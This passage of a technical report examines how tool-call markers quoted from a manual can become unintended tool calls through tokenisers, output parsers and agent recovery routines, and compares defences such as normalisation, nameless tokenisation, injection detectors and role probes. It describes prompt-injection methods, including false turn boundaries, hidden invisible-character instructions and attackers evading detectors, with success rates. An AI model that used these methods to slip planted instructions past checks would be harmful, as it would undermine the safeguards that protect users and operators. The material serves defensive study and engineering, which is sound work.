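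How the page reaches the agent probably matters too. If the agent fetches it as a tool result, keeping its markers as ordinary tokens should remove much of the risk on models such as Llama-3.1, but less of it on Qwen3-8B. If the user pastes it into a message, the benefit may be small unless the system message includes an instruction to treat the text as data.

Markers are probably rare in everyday tool results. Zhan and colleagues examined 545 harmless AgentDojo outputs from banking, Slack and travel tasks. Their safer encoding would not have changed any of the outputs, so none contained a control-token marker for the three models they checked. An agent that reads software documentation would encounter markers more often.

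The copying and counting test by Yang and colleagues used harmless text, but models scored low because a model trying to copy a marker exactly may produce the real control token, and a token that ends a turn cuts the answer short. A help-desk agent quoting the manual's sample call to a user could likewise produce the real token that opens a tool call, even though the call was only meant as an example.

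## How output parsers mistake quoted text for a tool call

If the help-desk agent quotes the manual's sample call in its summary, the output parser has to tell the quotation apart from a real call. Most parsers read only the characters in the reply, and an exact quotation has the same characters as a real call.

### Inside vLLM's Hermes parser

The Hermes parser reads the call format of the Hermes 2 Pro models, which Qwen3 also uses. In version 0.25.0, vLLM handles a finished reply in five steps:

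1. The parser searches the decoded text for the opening marker. If it finds none, it returns the whole reply as ordinary text.
2. It collects the text between each opening marker and the next closing marker. If no closing marker follows, it takes everything up to the end of the reply.
3. It reads each collected piece as JSON.
4. It builds a tool call from the "name" and "arguments" fields of each piece.
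5. It returns the calls, together with any text before the first opening marker.

Suppose the model writes the following summary, in which OPEN and CLOSE stand for the two markers.

> This page explains how to delete a ticket. Here is a sample call: OPEN {"name": "delete_ticket", "arguments": {"ticket_id": 4821}} CLOSE. Deletion is permanent, so it's best to check the ticket ID first.

The parser returns a delete_ticket call, which deletes ticket 4821. The user sees the summary only up to "looks like this:", because step 5 drops everything after the first marker, including the warning that deletion is permanent.

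None of the steps checks the text around the sample, so quotation marks, the phrase "for example" and a Markdown code fence (the rows of backticks that set off code) make no difference if they are outside the markers. When vLLM creates the parser, it passes in the list of offered tools, but this code never compares the name in a call with that list. Escaping the angle brackets helps, because if the model writes them as HTML codes, step 1 finds no marker.

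A missing closing marker makes no difference if the sample ends the reply. If anything follows the JSON, even the backticks that close a code fence, step 3 fails.

### Broken samples and streamed replies

vLLM can also stream a reply, which means sending it in pieces while the model is still writing. The Hermes parser has separate code for this. Whenever new text arrives, the parser searches the whole reply so far and sends whatever it has not yet sent. It finds the tool's name with a text pattern, so it can send "delete_ticket" as soon as the closing quotation mark arrives, before the model has written any arguments. It then sends the arguments as raw text, without first requiring valid JSON.

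The same summary can therefore have different results depending on whether the developer has turned streaming on.

| What the reply contains | Finished reply | Streamed reply |
|---|---|---|
| The complete sample, with or without a code fence around it | Call to delete_ticket | Call to delete_ticket |
| The sample with no closing marker, then another sentence | Text only | The tool's name, then arguments with the sentence attached |
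| The sample with {...} in place of its arguments | Text only | The tool's name, then invalid arguments |
| One complete sample and one with {...} | Text only | Both names, with valid arguments for the complete sample |
| A remark that calls go between OPEN and CLOSE | Text only | Text that stops at the first marker |
| The same remark, then a genuine call to read a ticket | Text only, so the genuine call is lost | Text that stops at the first marker, and no call |

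Manuals often use dots as a placeholder. In a finished reply, the dots make step 3 fail, and after any failure the parser returns the entire reply as text with no calls. This happens to protect ticket 4821, but it also discards every other call in the reply, including any the model meant to make. A parser that skipped the broken piece and kept the rest would save the genuine call in the last row, but it would also run the complete sample in the fourth row.

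When a reply is streamed, the outcome depends on when the client acts. A client that waits for the end of the reply and checks the arguments would reject any that are not valid JSON. If the client instead acts as soon as the arguments form a complete object, it could delete the ticket in the second row before the extra sentence arrives.

Streaming makes some of this hard to avoid. Modular, which makes its own serving engine, explains in its documentation that a streaming parser has to commit to its output before the call is complete. Its engine converts arguments to the right type only when it parses a complete reply. While streaming, it has to choose a type in advance from the tool's schema (a description of the arguments the tool accepts).

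Quoting a tool-call marker is harmless if the parser reads the finished reply, but a parser that reads the reply as it streams cuts the user's answer off mid-sentence. It treats everything after the marker as part of a call, and because it never finds a tool name there, it misses any later call.

### Matching strings or token ids

The Hermes parser's streaming function receives the model's token ids as well as the text, but it doesn't use them. It therefore treats a control token the same as a series of ordinary tokens that spell the same marker. Some parsers make more use of ids. For example, vLLM's DeepSeek-V3.1 parser looks up the ids of its markers and fails to start if the tokeniser has none, but its first check on a finished reply still searches the text for the marker's characters.

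A parser that required the control token's id would treat the sample as text if the model had spelled out the marker in ordinary tokens, but would still parse it as a call if the model had copied the marker as a control token. It would also miss real calls from any model that writes its markers in ordinary tokens.

The `skip_special_tokens` option controls whether the decoder deletes special tokens. The Hermes parser turns it off for any request that offers tools, unless the request forbids the model from using them. According to a comment in the code, some models flag their tool-call markers as special, so deleting them before parsing "breaks tool calling".

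| How the model produced the marker | Option on | Option off |
|---|---|---|
| As a control token flagged special | The parser sees no marker | The parser sees the marker |
| As a control token not flagged special, as in Qwen3 | The parser sees the marker | The parser sees the marker |
| As ordinary tokens | The parser sees the marker | The parser sees the marker |

A developer who writes a custom parser and leaves the option on could get both errors at once. If the model's markers are flagged as special, the option removes them from every genuine call, which then goes to the user as text. A quoted call made of ordinary tokens keeps its markers, so the parser finds only quoted calls, which nobody intended to run.

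### Parsers that accept bare JSON

Llama models sometimes write a call as a plain JSON object with no marker in front. To catch these calls, the Llama parser in vLLM tries to read a JSON object from every opening brace in a finished reply. It turns any object with a "name" and either "arguments" or "parameters" into a tool call. It would therefore treat the manual's sample as a call even if a filter had removed both markers. The user would see none of the summary, because this parser returns no text alongside a call.

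This rule can also match text that isn't a sample call. Developers usually describe a tool to the model in JSON with the fields "name", "description" and "parameters". If a user asks what delete_ticket does and the model prints that description, the parser returns a call to delete_ticket with the schema from "parameters" as its arguments. A tool that checks its arguments would probably reject this call, since the schema contains no ticket number.

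Stray braces can instead suppress tool calls. The parser discards every call in a reply if any brace starts text that is not valid JSON, or an object without the required fields. A web address such as /tickets/{ticket_id} elsewhere in the summary would therefore stop the unintended call on ticket 4821, but it would also block a genuine call.

When streaming, vLLM's Llama parser checks for a call only if the reply begins with a brace or Llama's tool marker, so a summary that opens with a sentence is treated as text, even if it quotes a call later. Streaming therefore makes this parser stricter, although it makes the Hermes parser more lenient.

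Other projects use slightly different rules. *tool_parser/parsers/llama.rs*, a parser written in Rust, also accepts plain JSON without the marker. In EasyDeL, another library for running models, *easydel.inference.tools.parsers.llama_tool_parser* (Zare Chavoshi, 2025) reads only the first block of braces, plus any blocks joined to it by semicolons. If the sample comes first and the web address later, EasyDeL returns the call that vLLM would discard. It also splits the block at every semicolon, even inside a piece of text, so a genuine call to send the message "Fixed; please retry" would fail.

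llama.cpp's *chat-parser.cpp* is stricter about Llama calls. The object has to come at the start of the reply, after any reasoning, and "name" has to come before "parameters". The manual's sample uses "arguments", so it wouldn't match even at the start. Nor would a genuine call that used the same field name.

Ollama's parser uses both markers and bare JSON to detect tool calls. According to Ollama's *Streaming responses with tool calling*, the parser gets the prefix that opens a call from each model's chat template. Some models leave out the prefix they were trained to use, so the parser can fall back to reading JSON as a call. Ollama's developers saw this happen only at the start of a reply. The documentation for a copy of the parser package, *tools* (2025), indicates that the prefix can be a single brace or square bracket.

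Accepting bare JSON only at the start of a reply is a reasonable compromise, because most summaries begin with prose. It fails when the user asks for only the JSON from the manual, since the correct reply then consists entirely of a valid tool call.

### Alternative spellings and grammars

Developers also loosen parsers by making them accept incorrect markers. llama.cpp recognises five spellings of the marker that opens a group of calls in DeepSeek's format, including one with ordinary underscores, one with spaces, and one with a backslash before each underscore. According to *server*, a change to llama.cpp's code, two smaller models derived from DeepSeek R1 produce a variety of wrong opening tags.

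An author might also type the backslashed spelling in a Markdown file, where unescaped underscores can turn text into italics. Documentation that spells the marker this way would pass the parser's first check. The rest of the format is harder to match by accident, because the parser then looks for DeepSeek's genuine separator between the word "function" and the tool's name. For R1, the parser also requires a code fence around the arguments, so a general rule that ignored everything inside code fences would miss R1's real calls.

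LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, made a similar change for Qwen3 Coder. According to the release notes, version 0.3.21 began to accept calls that start with the function tag but lack the usual tool-call marker (LM Studio, 2025). This helps recover incomplete calls, but text quoted from a manual now needs fewer matching characters to trigger an unintended call.

llama.cpp's generic mode uses a grammar, a set of rules that limits what the model can write next, to make the whole reply a single JSON object. The object contains either a call under the key "tool_call" or prose under the key "response". If the model quotes the manual's sample, the quotation is inside the "response" text, where the parser doesn't look for calls.

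For many other formats, llama.cpp applies the grammar only after a trigger, such as an opening marker, appears in the reply. This ensures that genuine calls are well formed, but it could make a quotation more dangerous. If the model tried to quote an opening marker followed by dots, the grammar would block the dots and steer the model into writing a complete, valid call.

### How many calls a strict parser can miss

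Developers have good reason to accept imperfect calls. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, gave five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder 100 programming problems and a tool for running tests. They used vLLM's Hermes parser, as the general guidance for Qwen2.5 models recommends. The parser returned no calls from any of the five models, although a text-pattern search found call-like output in many of the replies.

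| Model size (billions of parameters) | Calls returned by the parser | Replies with call-like text, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 21 |
| 14 | 0 | 36 |
| 32 | 0 | 80 |

Wang and Sang found no bug in the parser. When they replayed 4,254 replies from all their experiments, the parser rejected none that its own rules should have accepted. In a separate test with customer-service tasks, the parser missed 789 replies that looked like tool calls, and all of them lacked the markers it needed.

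On 100 simple function-calling questions from BFCL, a standard benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored zero with the Hermes parser. When Wang and Sang ignored the markers and searched the same replies for JSON, they recovered well-formed calls from 97, and 92 of those passed the benchmark's official check. They also tried a template and parser made for this model. Replacing both recovered calls from 196 of 200 questions, but replacing only one recovered none, because the template and parser then used different formats.

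The 97 recovered calls are strong evidence that bare-JSON parsing can fix missed calls for this model, but they don't show how often it produces false ones, because the benchmark's questions were meant to produce calls. The closest figure for false calls comes from Wang and Sang's check of their text pattern, in which human reviewers agreed with 36 of 40 classifications of a reply as containing a call. The other four suggest that a lenient search makes mistakes even in replies to ordinary programming problems, though the sample is small and involves only one tool.

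Restoring the calls also did little to increase the number of solved tasks. On 115 customer-service tasks, the matching template and parser raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636, but solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Agents that recover leaked calls

When a serving engine misses a call, the raw markup or JSON "leaks" into the text of the reply. Some agents search that text and run what they find. *PDE-Agents* (2026), a system that runs engineering simulations, does this for Qwen2.5-Coder in up to four passes:

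1. Read the whole reply as JSON.
2. Extract JSON from Markdown code fences.
3. Extract the first block in braces.
4. Repair JSON that has been cut off, for example by adding the missing brackets.

If the help-desk agent used these rules, a code fence would make the manual's sample easier to find, but the third pass would find it even without one. The repair step adds a different risk when a reply reaches its length limit in the middle of a number. If the reply ended after the first two digits of 4821, closing the brackets would produce a valid call to delete ticket 48.

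The coding agent in *selfware 0.2.2* looks for tool calls in JSON and Markdown code blocks as well as in its own tags. People normally put code in such blocks to show it without running it, so under these rules the same formatting can mean either "show this" or "run this".

A code change titled *refactor* contains another recovery routine, from a program named poc-agent. If the engine returns no tool calls, the agent searches the text for tool-call markers. Before searching, it deletes all spaces and line breaks between each opening angle bracket and the next closing one, because streaming sometimes inserts them into tags. If someone had put a space inside the manual's marker to disable it, this step would remove the space and restore the marker.

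The deletion also applies to the arguments of a genuine call. The shell command `sort < tickets.txt | head -n 5 > top.txt` contains both brackets, so the agent would change it to `sort <tickets.txt|head-n5> top.txt`. The shell would then try to run a program named `head-n5`, which doesn't exist, and would still empty `top.txt`.

Recovery can also run a quoted call that the engine returned as text. Suppose the summary quotes two sample calls, one complete and one with dots for its arguments. vLLM's Hermes parser fails on the dots and returns the finished reply as text. poc-agent receives no calls, so it searches the text again, skips the broken sample and accepts the complete one. Each component's design is defensible, but together they delete the ticket. The agent then removes the markup from the conversation history to keep it tidy, which would make the mistake harder to trace.

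OpenClaw is more selective about which text it turns into a call. Some local models write a tool's name in square brackets, followed by JSON and an end marker. According to OpenClaw's *local models*, the agent converts this text only if the name exactly matches a tool registered for that turn, and otherwise hides the block from the user. The manual's call to delete_ticket would still pass this check.

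LiveKit, a framework for voice agents, never extracts tool calls from text. Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, explains that extracting them for every model family would be fragile and would interfere with streaming. As a result, when a missed call is left in the text, LiveKit doesn't run it. The framework passes the markup to its speech software, and the agent reads it aloud to the caller.

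Rejecting leaked calls with an error can also cause problems. roomote (2026), a bot that works on the coding agent Roo Code, described models that occasionally wrote XML tags in their text instead of making a proper tool call. Roo Code returned an error, but the message was too short to identify the problem, and the models repeated the mistake until the task stalled. The proposed fix was a longer error message. An agent that rejects text containing these tags might also reject a correct summary that quotes them, and a better explanation of the calling format wouldn't help the model answer the user's question.

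### Calls inside a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the engine separates the reasoning from the reply. The reasoning may include a draft of a call that the model then doesn't make. For example, the help-desk model could copy the sample into its reasoning, add that the user only wants a summary, and then write a reply with no markup.

Developers have made opposite decisions about text in a model's reasoning that looks like a tool call. In March 2026, LM Studio 0.4.7 fixed "unintended parsing of tool calls within reasoning blocks" (LM Studio, 2026). The following month, ZenoAFfectionate (2026) proposed in *Fix Qwen3 reasoning tool calls embedded inside think* that vLLM extract such calls. vLLM 0.19 moved everything before the end of the reasoning into a separate field and searched only the remaining text for tool calls, so the genuine calls that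 Qwen3.5 sometimes put in its reasoning never ran.

The proposal copies any valid call from the reasoning into the reply, where the normal parser can find it. One user reported that, with a Qwen3.6 model, the share of clean runs rose from about 20 to 40 per cent in a test of 20 runs. Others said the fault was blocking their work. The fix would help them, but its description includes no way to distinguish a call the model has decided to make from one it has only considered. If the model copied a sample call in Qwen's XML format while thinking, that call would run.

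A reviewer also pointed out that the proposal put recovered calls before the reply. The parser keeps only the text before the first marker, so it would have dropped the whole reply. Another user confirmed the problem and recommended putting the calls at the end.

llama.cpp has no single rule for this. Its parser for Kimi-K2 explicitly allows calls inside the reasoning. For its grammars, llama.cpp's *server*, a change that added streaming, specifies that the trigger for a reasoning model must come after the reasoning has ended.

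### Reported incidents

Most public reports describe missed calls. In *GLM 5.2 MAX stopped handling tool calls*, a user of Cursor 3.10.11 reported that the agent printed the markup for a file search and then stopped without finishing the task. In *Built-in GLM 5.2 intermittently prints raw tool-call markup*, a user repeated one harmless terminal command and found that the fault can be intermittent even when the prompt stays the same.

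Closed services have similar faults, although outsiders can't inspect the parser to find the cause. In the developer forum post *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user building a patient questionnaire reported that the text of the reply contained the arguments of a function call, including a name and date of birth.

Stankiewicz explained in *llama-chat : Do not throw when tool parsing fails* that the llama.cpp server used to shut down when a model produced text that looked like a tool call but was invalid, because no code handled the resulting error. A model that quoted a broken sample call from a manual might therefore have shut down the server for everyone using it. llama.cpp now returns such text to the user.

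Reports of text that wrongly led to an action are rarer. In its note about reasoning blocks, LM Studio acknowledges the problem more clearly than any other developer, but doesn't say whether any of the calls ran. Cursor did not confirm the user's report that its assistant had apparently tried to run an example.

The most visible damage occurred in OpenClaw, where a file-writing tool created files and folders whose names were pieces of JSON. Wu Long describes the bug report in *When Tool Call JSON Leaks Onto Your Filesystem*. An agent using the model Kimi K2.5 was supposed to search the web, but the model produced broken fragments of calls, and the tool received some of them as file paths. Wu Long blames the parser for letting incomplete calls through and the tool for accepting impossible-looking paths. The account is second-hand and gives no version number. The case shows how a parsing failure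 can cause an unwanted action, but it doesn't involve quoted text, because the fragments came from calls the model was trying to make.

These reports don't show how often either error happens, because nobody counted the calls that worked. They probably also underrepresent unintended calls. A missed call leaves strange markup on the screen, but when the parser runs a quoted sample, the call looks like the model's decision, and the user may never suspect the parser.

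## Defences before the model reads the text

Before the model reads the manual page, the help-desk agent's software can clean up unusual characters, stop marker text from becoming control tokens, or run a classifier to check for planted instructions. A later component can undo changes to the text, so the order of these steps also matters.

### Normalising before checking

A filter that checks the Japanese manual before another component applies NFKC will miss the markers and approve the page. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, describes this mistake as validating input before canonicalising it (converting it to a standard form).

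In MITRE's example, a program should open files only in a folder named safe_dir. It checks that the path starts with `/safe_dir/` before working out where the path leads. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes the check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads to the top of the file system. The corrected program works out the destination first and then checks it. OpenSSF's *CWE-180*, part of a guide to secure Python, gives the same advice for strings in general.

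In the help-desk system, a safe order would be:

1. Decode the page once, for example from HTML.
2. Apply the same normalisation that later components apply, and remove any unwanted invisible characters.
3. Search the result for markers and deal with them.
4. Send exactly that text to the tokeniser.

MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. A manual about HTML might contain `&amp;lt;` so that readers see `&lt;` on the page. Decoding it once produces `&lt;`, but decoding it again produces `<`, which could complete a marker.

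Because NFKC damages some text, developers may check a normalised copy and send the model the original. A filter that searches the copy for DeepSeek's genuine markers will miss them, because NFKC changes them, but the model will still receive them in the original.

If no later component applies NFKC, the developer can leave it out of step 2, and the full-width sample stays ordinary text. SentencePiece normalises text inside the tokeniser, so the check should use the normalisation rule stored with the model.

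### Comparing raw and normalised text

Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, recommends examining both the raw and the normalised text. For markers, there are four possible results.

| Marker in the raw text | Marker after NFKC | Example | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A page without sample calls | Neither version needs treatment |
| No | Yes | The Japanese manual | A later NFKC step would create a marker |
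| Yes | No | A DeepSeek marker | The original is live, but the normalised copy looks safe |
| Yes | Yes | The English manual | Both versions need treatment |

NFKC changes a lot of ordinary Japanese text, so a difference between the two versions is not a warning sign by itself. A marker that appears in only one version is much more informative. Schwarz also recommends logging the characters that normalisation drops, which would help a developer work out why a harmless page had triggered a tool call.

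### Removing invisible characters

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) recommends removing tag characters and suspicious zero-width sequences before the model reads the text, because these invisible characters can hide instructions. The paper tested whether models follow such instructions, and found that models with tools could decode text they would otherwise have ignored. The highest success rates, 69 to 100 per cent, occurred only when the prompt also explained how to decode the text.

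Deleting text can create a dangerous string, which MITRE lists as a separate weakness, *CWE-182*. In one of the entry's examples, a filter that removes `../` turns the path `.../...//` into `../`, the string it was meant to block. When removing tag characters, AWS solved the same problem by repeating the removal until the text stopped changing. A filter that deletes markers needs the same loop, which always ends because every deletion makes the text shorter.

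The loop should also include normalisation. The sanitiser in *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a test of defences against hidden messages in model output, applies NFC and then removes all Unicode format controls, a category that includes most invisible characters. If a format control stood between a letter and a combining accent, removing it leaves the two adjacent, and the text is no longer in NFC. Applying NFC again would merge them before the marker check.

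Removing every invisible character damages ordinary writing. The examples below come mainly from two Unicode Consortium documents, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) and *Special Areas and Format Characters*.

| Character | Ordinary use | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) | Persian and Malayalam spelling | The Persian for "a letter" becomes "names" |
| Zero-width joiner (U+200D) | Sinhala spelling and combined emoji | "Sri Lanka" looks wrong in Sinhala, and a family emoji splits into separate people |
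| Zero-width space (U+200B) | Word and line breaks in Thai, Khmer and Myanmar text | The text loses its break points |
| Tag characters | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales | The flag may become a plain black one |

The Unicode Consortium recommends allowing the two joiners only where a language needs them. Its rules permit a non-joiner between letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, and either joiner after a virama, a sign that suppresses a vowel in Indic scripts. A joiner inside the word tool_call meets neither condition, so a filter that follows these rules would remove it, and the marker check would then find the marker. The rules cover identifiers, such as web addresses, so a filter for ordinary text would also need an exception for emoji.

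*enclawed* (2026), a security layer for AI assistants, is less selective. It removes both joiners and the zero-width space everywhere, so it would change the meaning of the Persian example. It then inserts a zero-width character before each line of three backticks, to stop a document from closing the code block that encloses it. A later cleaning step could remove this character and undo the protection.

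A sanitiser damages less text if it cleans only suspicious documents. *STEGOGUARD-LM* tests a version that cleans text containing suspicious Unicode and leaves other text unchanged.

### Five treatments for markers

The English manual contains exact markers in plain ASCII, so normalisation doesn't affect them. The software needs a rule for handling them. The table shows what a Qwen3 model would receive in place of the marker that opens the sample call.

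| Treatment | What the model receives | Text preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | No |
| Mask | A placeholder, such as "[removed]" | No |
| Escape | A full-width look-alike, ＜tool＿call＞ | No |
| Encode with `split_special_tokens` | The control token | Yes |
| Nameless tokenisation | Ordinary tokens that spell the marker | Yes |

The fourth treatment fails here because `split_special_tokens` doesn't cover markers that lack the special flag. Yang and colleagues found this gap in more than half of the tokenisers they audited.

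Escaping a marker by replacing it with a full-width look-alike fails if NFKC runs later, because NFKC turns the look-alike back into the original marker. Replacing the Latin a in "call" with a Cyrillic а would survive NFKC, but anyone who copied the sample from the agent's answer would get a call that looked right but didn't work.

### How nameless tokenisation works

Nameless tokenisation, which Yang and colleagues propose, keeps each control token in the vocabulary but removes the string that normally produces it. The model can still receive the token, but no text in a message can create it. The software prepares a content encoder once:

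1. Copy the model's tokeniser.
2. Empty the copy's table of added tokens, which the tokeniser normally searches first.
3. Remove the step that automatically adds markers at the beginning or end of a text.

It then builds each prompt as follows:

1. Run the chat template with a placeholder in place of each message.
2. Cut the resulting string wherever the template wrote a control-token marker, and replace each marker with its id.
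3. Put the real messages back in place of the placeholders.
4. Encode everything between the control tokens with the content encoder.
5. Send the finished list of ids to the model, not a string.

The software finds the template's markers before the manual page enters the prompt, so it can't treat markers in the page as part of the template. The content encoder therefore meets the condition for safe tokenisation by design, and the developer doesn't need a list of dangerous strings. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test of altered markers with this method, none of the markers produced a control token.

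Step 4 encodes the template's ordinary words and the neighbouring message as one piece. If the software encoded them separately, the tokeniser might split the text differently where they meet, giving the model a sequence unlike those in its training. With the combined method, every prompt without markers in its messages produced the same token ids as before.

Some details need care in practice:

- Tool descriptions and the arguments of earlier calls can also contain marker text, so they should have placeholders too.
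- A template that inspects a message before deciding how to format it may behave differently when it sees a placeholder.
- Emptying the table of added tokens might not be enough for Kimi-K2, because of the tool markers in its base vocabulary.

The guarantee also doesn't cover an application that accepts token ids directly from its users.

### Effects on accuracy

Yang and colleagues' marker-fidelity test uses 200 tasks to measure how much each treatment damages text that contains markers. Each task puts a short block, such as a log entry with an embedded conversation, into a user's message. The model has to copy the block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers or replace each one with "REDACTED". The table gives average percentage accuracy across five models. The last column covers 296 ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about a passage.

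| Treatment | Copy | Name first | Count | Redact | All marker tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 | 89.1 |
| Delete | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 89.1 |
| Mask | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 | 89.0 |
| Escape | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 | 88.6 |
| Nameless tokenisation | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 | 88.9 |

Nameless tokenisation's advantage comes mostly from copying and naming markers, tasks that require the markers' exact text. It was only slightly better than escaping at counting, and worse than both masking and escaping at redaction. Masking might be good enough for an agent that only needs to know that a marker was present.

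Scores on the ordinary tasks barely changed because their text contained no markers to treat. Four of the five models scored the same under every treatment, and the small differences came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose answers can vary slightly between runs. These results show that the treatments don't affect text without markers, but the marker tasks are the better guide for an agent that reads software manuals.

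The test didn't include `split_special_tokens`. For four of the five models, every control token in the template has the special flag, so applying this setting only to messages might work about as well as nameless tokenisation. For the fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, most of the markers would remain control tokens.

When the help-desk agent quotes the sample exactly, the output parser can still mistake the quotation for a real tool call. Deleting, masking or escaping the markers reduces this risk, except with parsers that accept bare JSON.

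### Effects on planted instructions

Stopping markers from working can make some attacks more successful. Nameless tokenisation raised the success rate of false system turns from 46.9 to 68.0 per cent, because the planted instruction then stayed in the user's turn. Success also rose to 64.5 per cent with deletion, 61.8 per cent with masking and 59.7 per cent with escaping. All four treatments stop the false boundary from working, which supports this explanation. However, the effect varied widely between models. Under nameless tokenisation, success rose from 8.8 to 51.7 per cent on Gemma-4-31B but fell from 100.0 to 71.3 per cent on Qwen3.8-27B.

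The treatments work better on some models when a system message tells the model to treat the user's text as data. The table shows the percentage of false user turns that succeeded with this instruction.

| Model | None | Delete | Mask | Escape | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3 | 45.3 | 23.6 | 54.1 | 50.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.0 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45.9 | 66.6 | 59.1 | 51.7 | 41.2 |

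Deletion and masking worked better than nameless tokenisation on the first two models, probably because they also remove the visible shape of a turn boundary. On Qwen3.8-27B, however, both made the attack more successful than no treatment did. No defence is best for every model, but nameless tokenisation is a sensible default when the agent needs the document's exact text, and the extra sentence adds almost no overhead.

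Attackers who adapt to a token-level defence can regain much of their lost success, for example by finding ordinary tokens that act like markers, as Zhan and colleagues did on three of four model families. This limitation matters less for accidents, because the text that causes them, such as a manual page, isn't changed to get around the defence.

Changing the model can provide stronger protection, but with a greater loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues also tested a model trained with ASIDE, a method that represents instructions and data differently inside the model. None of their four attacks succeeded more than 0.3 per cent of the time, with or without nameless tokenisation. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent for a similar model without ASIDE.

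### Injection detectors and false alarms

An injection detector is a classifier that reads each tool result and blocks any that seems to contain a planted instruction. It classifies the text by its meaning, so it can catch attacks that use no markers. It can also block harmless results and prevent the agent from finishing its task.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured these false alarms with two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a model or any planted text, so all the results were harmless, and then ran fifteen detectors on the results. The table shows six of the detectors. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo attacks each detector caught when Liu set its threshold to allow 1 per cent false alarms.

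| Detector | AgentDojo results wrongly flagged (%) | AgentDojo tasks blocked (%) | τ-bench results wrongly flagged (%) | AgentDojo attacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 11.0 | 2.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 |
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 97.9 | 93.1 | 23.4 |

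One of the results that PIGuard flagged was a confirmation that read "Password updated." The detector gave it the maximum score for an attack.

Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its results, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of results. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of results and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with n results is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. AgentDojo tasks average about 3.5 results. For ProtectAI v2, with p = 0.301, the formula gives about 71 per cent, close to the 69.1 per cent that Liu measured.

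Tests on ordinary prose don't predict these errors. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5 per cent of web pages and 1.2 per cent of emails. Formatting had a large effect on PIGuard, which flagged 24.6 per cent of harmless README files (the introductory pages of software projects) but only 5.6 per cent after Liu removed their markup. Detectors could make similar errors on manuals, so the developer of an agent that reads manuals should test a detector on the agent's own documents.

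Detection rates also varied with the source of the attacks. PIGuard caught 95.1 per cent of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark whose material appears in PIGuard's training data, but 2.1 per cent of those in AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs performed best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no copies of those benchmarks' attacks in the parts of its training data that the audit covered. All the attacks came from existing benchmarks, so attackers who studied a particular detector would probably evade it more often.

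Even a perfect injection detector might not help with the help-desk manual. The page contains no planted instruction, so the detector would correctly classify it as harmless, and its markers would reach the tokeniser unchanged. A false alarm would prevent the deletion, but the user wouldn't get a summary.

### Role probes

A role probe checks whether the model has mistaken where a piece of text came from. The software that builds the prompt has a record of which text came from a tool, so it can compare this with the role the model seems to assign to that text. If the model treats part of a tool result as the user's words, the probe raises an alarm. The probe runs while the model is reading, slightly later than the other defences, but it can raise the alarm before the model replies.

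Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a passage. This caught every attack in a simple test, but the attacker could defeat it by adding one sentence that told the model to attribute everything to a tool. With that sentence added, Gemma 4 31B missed all the attacks and Qwen3.5-27B missed three-quarters of them.

Like the classifier that Ye and colleagues used, the probe reads the model's internal activity. It predicts whether each token belongs to a tool result. Edelman and colleagues trained it on artificial conversations in which random tokens filled the space between real role markers, so the speaker could be identified only from the markers. The training data contained no attacks.

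The probe scores every token in a tool result and uses the most suspicious score for the whole result. An attacker therefore can't hide a false message by surrounding it with harmless text, which might work if the probe averaged the scores. In the simple test, the probe flagged all 1,000 attacked conversations and none of the 1,000 clean ones, and the sentence that had defeated the first method made no difference.

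A broader test used AgentDojo, Edelman and colleagues' own tool tasks and a public set of agent conversations. It counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, since a detector matters most for those. On both models, the probe could catch more than 99 per cent of these attacks without a false alarm. It also did better than classifiers trained directly on attack examples.

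These results are strong, but the probe detects only text that the model assigns to the wrong role, so it won't catch an instruction that the model correctly recognises as part of a tool result and follows anyway. The probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, so developers who use a closed model through an online service can't add one themselves.

For accidents, a probe has an advantage over an injection detector because it doesn't depend on the author's intent. If the help-desk model treated the sample call as its own, the probe might detect that part of the manual no longer registered as a tool result. Edelman and colleagues didn't test harmless pages with markers, so it is unclear how often this would work or how many useful pages the probe would flag. It also wouldn't help if the user pasted the manual into a message, because it only distinguishes tool results from everything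 else.

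## Defences between the model's output and the tool

If the output parser treats the sample call quoted by the help-desk agent as a request to delete ticket 4821, several checks can still catch the request before the tool runs. Most check the form of the call, which helps little here because the sample is a valid call to an available tool.

### Recognising markers by token id

Unlike the Hermes parser, vLLM's newer parsing engine can distinguish a control token from the same text written in ordinary tokens. The scanner compares the token ids in each new piece of a reply with a list of marker ids. It records a marker wherever an id matches and passes everything else on as plain text.

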